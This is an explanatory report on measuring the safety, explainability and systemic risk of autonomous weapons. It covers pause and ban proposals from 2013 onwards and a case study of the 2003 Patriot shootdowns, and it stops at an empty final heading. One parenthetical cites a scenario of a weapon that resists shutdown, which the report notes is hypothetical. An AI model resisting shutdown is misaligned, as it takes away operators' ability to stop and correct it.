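# Measuring the Safety, Explainability and Systemic Risk of Autonomous Weapons

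## What autonomous weapons are and what there is to measure

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. A person usually also decides where and for how long it operates, but its sensors and software determine what it strikes and when. Navies have had such weapons for decades, and those cause little controversy. Newer ones are cheap drones with image-recognition software, and governments have argued over them in Geneva since 2014 under a United Nations treaty on conventional arms.

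Some of that argument is about morality, which no experiment will settle, but much of it is about facts: how often these weapons attack the wrong thing, whether anyone can find out why, and whether they make war between states more likely. Some experts have proposed halting the weapons until research answers those questions. Anyone who takes that proposal seriously has to know what can be measured, and on which weapons.

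### A gun, a radar hunter and a drone

Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the laws of war, describes how they work. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors measure something such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. Software compares the measurement with a stored "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, and a match triggers the attack. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar definition from the US Defense Department as the most commonly cited, that of a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention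 by an operator". Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts mines as simple autonomous weapons.

A warship's close-in defence gun uses radar to track objects flying towards the ship and a computer to pick out those that move like a missile. In automatic mode, the gun fires on them without waiting for a sailor, who would take too long, though a sailor watches and can stop it. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the late 1980s, gives its crew less control. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a target to dive into. The crew picks the area, and the Harpy homes on whichever matching radar transmits there. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) treats it as an early autonomous weapon whose simple tracking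 made it predictable.

A drone that finishes its attack without a radio link is harder to classify. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many piloted drones never reach a target. The common remedy is software that soldiers call last-mile autonomy. The operator finds a vehicle on the video feed and marks it, and the software steers the drone over the last stretch even after the link drops. This drone falls outside the definition because a person chose the vehicle, and the ICRC says that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

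A drone counts as an autonomous weapon if its software selects the target. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes a Russian drone that flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 with no antenna for reaching an operator. Its crew had sent it towards a petrol station, and the software selected the aim point from the kinds of object its developers had trained it to recognise, most likely propane tanks. Such a drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer as a last-mile drone, so an inspector who looked only at the hardware could not tell them apart.

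### Why the definition is in dispute

It is often unclear where the operator's choice of target ends. US policy counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has chosen the target, or a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan finds nothing in the policy that settles whether a person has selected the targets if the drones then search nearby for single tanks. A weapon's category can also depend on its operating mode. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of the C-RAM, a defense against rockets and mortar shells, which can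 fit more than one US definition.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues report a complaint that the US definition is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* criticises Britain's 2011 definition, which was far narrower. It required a system to understand "higher level intent and direction", which probably no weapon in service then could do. Such a narrow definition lets a government oppose autonomous weapons without giving up any that it owns. A similar advantage may explain why China in 2018 backed a legal ban limited to weapons that meet criteria Hepworth and colleagues call technologically and logically implausible.

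Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a different test. A system meets it if it needs machine learning to work and the learned part contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if only as advice. Unlike the ICRC's definition, this test excludes mines and includes software that lists targets for an officer to approve.

Negotiators have also failed to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, though many of them hoped the phrase would separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Holland Michel (2026) writes in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* that some take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others extend it to an engineer who coded part of the targeting during development. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft in Geneva at the end of 2025, covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention,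 and left room to exclude certain types later.

Any error rate depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. The record is decades long if the definition includes the naval guns, and most of it comes from places without civilians. Excluding the guns leaves a few years of drone use, some of it over towns.

It also affects any statement about how widely such weapons are used in late 2026. Armed forces routinely use supervised defensive systems, and both sides in Ukraine use last-mile drones. Salon's analysis *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) finds no reliable count of drones with any AI targeting or guidance, but estimates that they are a small percentage of the millions flown. Sources disagree about drones that select their own targets. In УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*,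 a Ukrainian regiment's analyst says the systems now in the field largely keep a human in the loop, but a former Ukrainian defence minister says Ukraine has struck targets in Crimea with a drone that chose them itself.

### Written rules and learned ones

The Harpy follows rules that engineers wrote, roughly of the form "if the signal lies in this band, turn towards it". An engineer can read such a rule and work out what the weapon will do with a signal that nobody has tried. Hand-written rules are poor at picking a truck out of a video of a field, so developers use machine learning for such tasks. They collect thousands of labelled images, of trucks or fuel tanks or people, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. Engineers cannot readily tell from these numbers what the model relies on. A model trained to recognise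 battle tanks, for example, could be relying on the outline of a turret or on the mud around most of the tanks in the photographs.

Testing is harder too. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the common practice of splitting images at random, training the model on one part and testing it on the other. The test images then come from the same places, seasons and cameras as the training images, so a high score shows only that the model does well on similar images. Performance can fall rapidly when conditions differ from the training data, sometimes in ways that a person would think irrelevant. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this "brittleness" and give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

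War changes the conditions as well. Colijn and Podar mention new uniforms. In Zaporizhzhia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the defences now include plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off image recognition. A test result from before the sheeting went up says little about the weeks after. (Colijn and Podar also list more exotic dangers, such as a weapon that resists shutdown, but they illustrate those with invented scenarios and cite no weapon that has behaved that way.)

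### Reliability, safety, explainability, systemic risk

*Reliability* is how often a system does what its designers meant it to do under stated conditions. *Safety* is how rarely it causes unintended harm under stated conditions. *Explainability* is how well people can learn why a system acted as it did and predict what it will do. *Systemic risk* arises when many systems and actors interact, and tests of a single weapon do not reveal it. A weapon can do well on one of these and badly on another.

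A safety figure for an autonomous weapon means very little without the conditions it applies to. On a test range, a tank-hunting drone might attack 95 of every 100 tanks it flies over and mistake only 1 in 100 other vehicles for a tank. If it performs the same over a farming district with 20 tanks and 980 tractors, vans and buses, it will attack about 19 tanks (0.95 × 20) and about 10 civilian vehicles (0.01 × 980). Roughly a third of its attacks will then be *false engagements*, attacks on a person or object that was not a lawful or intended target. Over a desert that holds only an armoured column, the same drone would hit no civilian vehicles.

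Suppose an investigator wants to know why the drone struck a particular bus. The log contains a picture, the label "tank" and a confidence of 0.93. These show the software's output, but not which part of the picture produced it or which other buses are in danger. A much cruder drone that attacked anything hot and longer than six metres would be easy to explain, but it would kill far more people.

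Suppose engineers fix the drone so that it almost never hits a bus. Two hostile states station these armed drones on either side of their border and program them to return fire. A warning shot from one side sets off a reply, and the reply sets off another, before any officer has had time to intervene. Every drone has worked as designed, but the result is *escalation*, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, that nobody wanted. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which a weapon on border patrol mistakes warning shots for an attack.

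In the Zaporizhzhia strike, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing three. Its image recognition may have worked perfectly, so an obvious test, such as whether the software could tell a propane tank from a parked car, might have found nothing wrong. The investigators were also lucky that the Russians had not encrypted the drone's computer. Specialists could read which kinds of object it was meant to attack, but even so they could name only its most likely target.

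### The legal duties behind the numbers

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, already applies to these weapons, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) lists the duties that matter most. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones (*distinction*). They must not attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage (*proportionality*). They must also take feasible *precautions* to spare civilians, such as checking the target or calling off the attack.

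These duties fall on people. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which target it will strike, so the ICRC reasons that a commander must judge in advance every strike it might make, over the whole area and time in which it is active. This is feasible for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea, but much less so for a drone that can fly over a town for an hour.

A false-engagement rate bears directly on distinction, but a rate measured in a laboratory would miss changes in a target's legal status. A soldier who is a lawful target at noon may be wounded or surrendering five minutes later, and an attack is then unlawful even though the label "soldier" is still correct. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a similar example of a civilian bus that carried troops for a while and then returned to civilian use. Proportionality is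 even harder to measure, because it compares the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage in one particular situation, and tests cannot establish the military value of a bridge on a given day. They can give the commander some of the inputs, such as how often the weapon errs in similar terrain. Explainability also matters legally, because the ICRC argues that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature, and so already prohibited, if its users cannot understand or predict what it will do.

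### Pause, ban or neither

A *pause*, or moratorium, is a time-limited halt on developing, deploying, transferring or using a class of weapon. A *release criterion* is a condition, set in advance, that someone must show has been met before the pause ends. For the imaginary tank hunter, the criterion might be that no more than one attack in a thousand is against a civilian vehicle when it operates over farmland in daylight, and that an independent laboratory has confirmed the figure. Without a release criterion, a pause ends when the time runs out or governments lose patience, regardless of what anyone has learned in the meantime.

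People who want a pause on autonomous weapons think that our current ignorance about them is dangerous and that research could reduce it. They also fear that armies will struggle to give up weapons they have come to depend on. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, asked states to adopt national moratoria as early as 2013 (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

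Supporters of a permanent ban doubt that research could make at least some autonomous weapons acceptable. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose functioning and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and to restrict all others. It doubts that anti-personnel autonomous weapons could be used in realistic combat without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, and it expects them to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. It also notes that states prohibited blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that humans cannot meaningfully control. Only part of the case for a ban depends on error rates. If it is wrong for a machine to kill a person at all, reducing mistakes would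 not remove the objection, and no weapon could meet a release criterion.

Others want neither. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and India's delegate warned against stigmatising emerging technologies. A former Pentagon official makes the military case in War on the Rocks, arguing that jamming disrupts remotely piloted weapons and that the war in Ukraine has made AI-enabled ones a necessity.

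Opponents of a halt also have a humanitarian argument. Even Colijn and Podar, who are critics, write that the greatest advantage proponents see is better precision, which would mean fewer deaths among soldiers and civilians. Soldiers make mistakes too, and unlike software, they can get tired, frightened or vengeful. If autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers, a pause would allow preventable deaths for as long as it lasted, and a ban would do so indefinitely.

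This claim compares the weapon with people, so testing it requires both the weapon's false-engagement rate and the *human baseline*, the measured error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions. A count of hits on tanks provides neither number. Testing the claim also requires an assumption about how often armies will attack. If a cheap drone halves the errors per attack but commanders order three times as many attacks, civilian deaths rise by half. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that such weapons already offer big humanitarian advantages, but gave no figures.

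## Proposals for a pause, 2013 to 2019, and what it was meant to find out

Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the UN Human Rights Council, called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons in his report to the Council, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). His main argument was about timing. People know too little about a weapon's risks to write good rules before it exists, but once armies have it, its availability and powerful vested interests may prevent any rules at all. Governments able to build autonomous weapons were then saying they had no plans to use them, so Heyns saw a rare chance to think before the weapons were used. He did not expect that restraint to last, since armies had also used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance at first.

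### A pause until states agree

Heyns asked every state to halt "at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of these weapons. He did not include research, and elsewhere he wrote that the importance of free scientific study weighs heavily against regulating it.

Heyns's proposed pause covered testing, which would have made it harder to learn error rates while the pause lasted. A state that complied could have trained image-recognition software in a laboratory, but it could not have flown an armed prototype over a range to count how often the prototype picked the wrong vehicle. Heyns evidently thought tests mattered, because he also asked states to be open about the metrics they use in them. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* quotes a version of his appeal that leaves out testing. That version would have let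 states learn much more.

He listed no exceptions. He wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but his examples of weapons already in use include the Harpy, which fits his definition. He also argued that a supervisor who has almost no time to override a machine is in practice not supervising it, and that reasoning might cover a naval gun in automatic mode. A government willing to comply therefore could not have been sure which of its existing weapons to stop using.

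The moratoria were to last, with no fixed end date, until states agreed on an international framework for the weapons. A panel of experts in fields such as law, robotics, military operations and ethics would propose the framework, and Heyns wanted its report within a year. The pause would therefore end with a diplomatic agreement, regardless of what research had found. He did put the burden of proof on those who want to deploy the weapons, who would have to show that a specific use should be allowed in particular circumstances. "Considerable proof will be required", he wrote, but he did not name a test or an error rate.

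His examples suggest why a single rate would not be enough. A weapon that only returns fire on a conventional battlefield might comply with the law of war, while one that has to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

Heyns also raised several possible systemic risks, but offered no way to measure them. If a country's own soldiers are not at risk, its public may lose interest in whether it goes to war. Wars might then become more frequent, so that total deaths rose even if each war killed fewer people. Autonomous systems might also behave unpredictably when they meet each other. Heyns was a little more concrete about explainability, suggesting that states could require recording devices in the weapons and a review of all the footage whenever a weapon had used lethal force. He also asked whether commanders would understand the programming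 well enough for a court to hold them criminally responsible, but did not say how to check this.

Twenty-six states acknowledged at the Council that the subject needed more debate, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, while Britain considered the existing rules sufficient. Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief, thought the subject should be handled as arms control and lobbied member states to move it there. Sixteen countries backed talks under the treaty on conventional arms, which brought the discussion to Geneva. The General Assembly can decide by majority, but the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few states can delay them.

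JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, were still asking for a binding treaty in August 2026. A moratorium begun in 2013 on Heyns's terms would therefore still be in force.

### A pause until machines make fewer errors than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted a pause because he thought the weapons might save civilians. Arkin (2015) points out that soldiers commit atrocities and also kill civilians through carelessness or error, under stress and at a pace he thinks no human was designed for. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. Its designers could also build it to avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress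 fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin believes this was one reason the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Arkin supported a moratorium on development and deployment at least until people had agreed on definitions of what they were regulating and determined whether the technology can bring humanitarian benefits. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he stated the condition more loosely, supporting a moratorium until the weapons "can be shown to be safe and effective". He would accept a ban if they could not reduce civilian harm.

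Arkin did not say how long this pause should last, but he expected the research to be slow. In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he estimated that ethical software was perhaps a decade or two away from battlefield use. He has also used the term "quasi-moratorium" for restrictions that bar the development of certain classes of weapon for at least ten years, with a review after five.

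Arkin's chapter describes his prototype program, called an ethical governor. Before a robot attacks, the governor compares the proposed attack with prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the commander's rules of engagement. It also checks that a human commander's order requires the attack, and it blocks the attack if either check fails. The weak point is that both checks rely on the robot having identified its target correctly. If the camera software labels a farmer with a rake as a rifleman, the governor applies the rules for attacking a rifleman. Arkin also acknowledges that ethical rules are abstract, open to interpretation and often in conflict with each other.

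The weapons that eventually passed would do narrow jobs, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter like the one between the two Koreas. Arkin would use them alongside soldiers, not as replacements, and in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency. These limits make his criterion easier to test, because an experimenter could send soldiers and robots through the same mock building and compare their mistakes.

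"Fewer errors than soldiers" is much closer to a release criterion than Heyns's framework, but it still leaves out a lot. Suppose soldiers search 1,000 rooms, 100 with a gunman and 900 with only civilians. They shoot civilians in 9 rooms and overlook 5 gunmen. A robot shoots civilians in 3 rooms and overlooks 30 gunmen. It makes fewer of the errors that Arkin cares about most, but more errors in total. He wants to reduce civilian harm while keeping the mission effective, so this robot probably fails, but the criterion does not specify how many overlooked gunmen would be acceptable, or whether the soldiers in the comparison are rested professionals or frightened conscripts.

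Heyns had already objected to this kind of yardstick. He wrote that human soldiers are capable of depravity but also of grace and compassion, and that a machine built to meet the minimum standard would never rise above it. This is partly a problem of measurement, because a count of false engagements does not record when a soldier could lawfully shoot an enemy but decides not to.

It is also hard to see what would have persuaded Arkin that the research had failed. He set no deadline, and he argued that AI researchers who declared the goal forever unreachable, even for narrow missions, would in effect be declaring artificial intelligence itself unattainable. Someone who reasons like this can always ask for more time, so Arkin may never have to honour his offer to accept a ban.

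Arkin told supporters of a ban that they would do better to ask for a moratorium, though he wrote in IEEE Spectrum that even this was hard to imagine. Armies have used autonomous weapons without waiting for a comparison with human soldiers, as the strike on Zaporizhzhia showed.

### The 2019 roadmap

By 2019 Arkin was working with people who wanted a ban. His co-authors on *Autonomous Weapon Systems: A Roadmapping Exercise* included Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, AI researchers who had campaigned against the weapons, and Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology. The roadmap tied a pause to research on systemic risk, safety and explainability.

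The version for IEEE Spectrum, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), opens by acknowledging that lethal autonomous weapons could fundamentally change humanity's relationship with violence in war and that they raise legal, ethical and strategic problems. It also accepts that AI could improve compliance with the law of war and reduce harm to non-combatants. A pause understandably appealed to a group with such mixed views, because it would halt weapons that some expected to be terrible while allowing research that might prove others right that they would save lives.

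Deciding when to end a pause requires conditions as well as research. For safety, a condition could follow Arkin's form, with a maximum rate of false engagements for a named mission and a comparison with people. For explainability, it could require operators to predict correctly, some minimum share of the time, what a weapon will do in situations they have not seen before. Systemic risk is the hardest to set a condition for, because nobody can run the same crisis a thousand times with autonomous weapons and a thousand times without them. Any threshold would have to rest on models or war games.

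Someone also has to judge whether a condition for ending a pause has been met. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires many states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Heyns pointed out that these reviews are internal and depend on the state's good faith, and that states cannot be made to disclose the results. If the offices that conduct these reviews also decided when a pause could end, rival states would have little reason to believe them.

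In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell later called critics' focus on accidental targeting "a strategic mistake". An argument based on errors weakens as the machines improve, while some dangers get worse. For example, a cheap drone that reliably hits its intended target would be well suited to massacres. The *CAIDP Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a later call for a moratorium, makes a similar point when it asks states to class the weapons as weapons of mass destruction because their lethality is scalable. Its moratorium would cover deployment and, like Heyns's, end when comprehensive regulations exist.

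### Defining what to stop

Critics of a pause doubt that anyone can define "autonomous" precisely enough. A supporter of a ban concedes much of this in Communications of the ACM, writing that autonomy is a set of features that engineers can add to many weapons and that an army can disguise its use. Heyns similarly noted that robots develop in small steps and that the same platform can serve civilian and military purposes. In 2012 a US defence advisory board recommended that the Pentagon give up debating levels of autonomy. In August 2024 much of the debate in Geneva was still about terminology, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*.

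One reply is that a pause needs only a list of what it covers. States could exempt existing defensive systems, as Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* suggests, which would exclude the naval guns from the pause. They could also limit the pause to weapons that target people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) called the definition "hotly contested" but said the talks up to then had concerned only fully autonomous, lethal, anti-personnel weapons. Another reply, which Heyns attributes to other experts, is to regulate intent or use rather than the technology.

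These replies seem good enough for the guns. They work less well for cheap drones, because states that agreed to pause only drones that select their own targets still could not tell from the hardware whether a rival had stockpiled that kind. Arkin's moratorium has the further problem that it would have to start before people agree on what it covers, since it is meant to last until they agree on definitions.

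### Whether rivals would comply

A state that pauses alone may be at a disadvantage in its next war. The prospects for a joint pause were poor even when the weapons were rarer. Russell (2022) counted 30 countries in favour of a treaty and wrote that the United States and Russia had joined forces against it. Heyns himself observed that states often abandon their initial intentions once a technology offers an advantage over an adversary.

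However, states have sometimes refrained from using certain weapons, or certain features of weapons, even in total war, according to a paper that Scharre co-wrote for CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank. The paper examines why restraint works in some cases and fails in others. Drawing on earlier research, it lists several factors, including how effective a weapon is and whether armies have deployed it. Both factors probably count against a pause more heavily now, after the drone war in Ukraine, than they did in 2019.

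National moratoria avoid part of this difficulty, since a government can adopt one without waiting for others. Heyns praised the United States for imposing "a form of moratorium" on itself in 2012, through a directive that barred autonomous weapons unless they went through certain procedures. He hoped other states would follow. But a government that imposes its own pause can also end it whenever it becomes worried enough about a rival. A joint pause would depend largely on whether states could check each other's compliance.

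### The cost of waiting

Some opponents of a pause expect it to become a ban in practice, or at least to keep safer weapons out of use. Heller (2023) thinks it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law of war better than human soldiers. Heller argues that critics compare the weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and feels no fear, and that decades of psychological research show no such soldier exists. Heyns reported an argument that armies would be obliged to use machines that did better than soldiers, much as some human rights groups have argued that armies with precision bombs should use them instead of less precise ones.

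The psychological research covers only the human side of the comparison. Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks a year and its soldiers hit the wrong target in 3 of every 100. If a machine would do so in 2 of every 100, each year of delay causes 100 additional wrongful attacks. If the machine would do so in 4 of every 100, each year of delay prevents 100. Without measurements, opponents of a pause are assuming the result that the pause is supposed to establish.

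Even on their assumption, a pause that permits research does no harm until a safer weapon is ready. After that, the harm depends on how the pause ends. Under Heyns's version, a safer weapon could sit in a laboratory for years while diplomats argued over a framework. A fixed release criterion would reduce this risk if tests could continue during the pause, but the people who set the criterion could still make it so strict that no weapon would ever pass.

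### The objection that no test can answer

Many supporters of a ban object to autonomous weapons regardless of their error rates. Heyns wrote that even if the weapons could comply with the law and would save lives overall, it might still be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, including enemy soldiers. He called this an overriding consideration, because if it is wrong, no level of technical competence can justify the weapons. One reason he gave is that a human being ought to make the decision and bear the weight of each death. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom he cites, goes further, arguing that any killing decided by a machine is arbitrary and therefore violates the right to life. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) similarly argues that concerns about human dignity would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

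Arkin answers that the present number of civilian deaths is also morally unacceptable, and that if a weapon could reduce it, those who refuse the weapon owe an explanation to the people it would have saved. This is a serious reply, but it would not persuade someone who thinks that certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences.

Supporters of a ban may still want a pause, since it keeps the weapons out of use while states negotiate, which was much of what Heyns wanted. Research could also settle part of what they ask for. A weapon could fall outside the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons if tests showed that its users can predict what it will do. The proposed ban on weapons that target people, however, would apply regardless of test results. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the states in Geneva had not yet addressed the targeting of people.

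## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Heyns and Arkin did not use error rates from combat in their arguments, although the 2003 invasion of Iraq had already produced some. For 30 days, US Army Patriot batteries watched for Iraqi missiles while many allied aircraft flew in the same airspace. The batteries shot down two of those aircraft, killing three people. British and American investigators later identified many of the causes.

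A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. The radar tracks flying objects within its view, and software classifies each track by features such as speed and path. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

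Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles, for which a high risk of mistakes was acceptable. When the Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use this mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley thinks the experience left the Army complacent. By 2002, its guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

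### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew saw on their screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. Patriot crews had no orders to shoot at aircraft in this war, but they were allowed to defend themselves against such missiles.

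The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they reflected the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Investigators could read these criteria because people had written them, but they could not read a learned model's criteria in the same way.

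A second check, *identification friend or foe* (IFF), should have saved the aircraft. Allied aircraft carried an IFF device that answered a radio signal with a code. The battery asked for the encrypted code, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They therefore knew little about what else was in the air.

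The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their practice had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. They fired, in compliance with their rules of engagement, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

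Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The British account of the Tornado shootdown, in which the crew decided to fire, fits that description, so the Patriot may not have been operating as an autonomous weapon that night. They attribute such confirmations to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubts. This explanation seems right about the crew's training, but the crew had very little other evidence. Their IFF query had gone unanswered, and nobody had told them that a friendly aircraft was coming.

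### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to US Central Command (Fox News, *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, says the battery had been mistaken for an enemy one. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes in *Machine Failing* (2024) that Patriot radars locked on to allied aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. In his last e-mail home, the Navy pilot Nathan White listed avoiding Patriots among his top concerns (UPI, 2003).

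A Patriot shot White down near Karbala on 2 April. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries had begun keeping their launchers on standby so that commanders could check a target again before firing, but the software stayed in automatic mode. That night, interference between radars created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Ding explains that such "ghost tracks" could appear when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft.

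An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired at the false track. The Patriot's newest missile has its own seeker, which searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found White's F/A-18 instead.

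The standby rule was meant to add human control, but it turned a routine order to prepare into an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because, in its view, there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriots engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot batteries.

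These figures support very different descriptions of the weapon's safety. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which sounds excellent. But the Patriots attacked only 11 targets, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their attacks were false engagements. (Ding gives 25%, or three of 12, by including the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot fired nothing.)

As with the imaginary tank hunter over farmland, a low error rate can produce many wrong attacks when harmless objects far outnumber real targets. The Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one. Suppose, for illustration, that the software raises an alarm for 95% of enemy missiles and 0.1% of friendly aircraft. For each enemy missile, there would be an average of 0.95 true alarms and 4 false ones (4,000 × 0.001), so about four in five alarms would be false (4 ÷ 4.95).

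The next table keeps those two assumed rates fixed and changes only the traffic.

| Friendly aircraft per enemy missile | False alarms per enemy missile | True alarms per enemy missile | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.95 | 81% |

A crew in Iraq should have expected most of this software's alarms to be wrong, even though a crew under mass missile attack would be right to trust it. The Board similarly wrote that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. To keep false alarms to one in ten at a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to one, the software could misidentify no more than about one in 38,000 friendly aircraft.

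The assumed 0.1% is probably not the Patriot's real false-alarm rate. It would have meant 41 false alarms in 41,000 sorties, but the batteries shot down only two aircraft. The software may have done better, or crews and IFF replies may have stopped most of the false alarms before anyone fired. The Board's public summary gives no count of false alarms, and the full report is classified. Sorties are also a crude denominator, because one flight could pass several batteries. The Board thought the batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so that even a very rare failure could kill someone.

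### What the tests had found

Tests and exercises had already revealed most of these problems. IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Operational tests had also shown that a Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode. A member of the Army's investigating team later told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

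Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Officials fixed the requirements at the start, contractors built the system, and soldiers tried it near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. Government auditors found that in earlier rounds of Patriot development, the Army had begun production even though tests had shown major problems. A release criterion might have helped, because it would have required the Army to correct the known faults before using the weapon.

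The ghost tracks would have been harder to find in tests because they required several radars close together. The errors were also rare. At one shootdown per 20,000 flights, a trial with 500 friendly flights would have about a 98% chance of recording no shootdowns.

### What the Army changed

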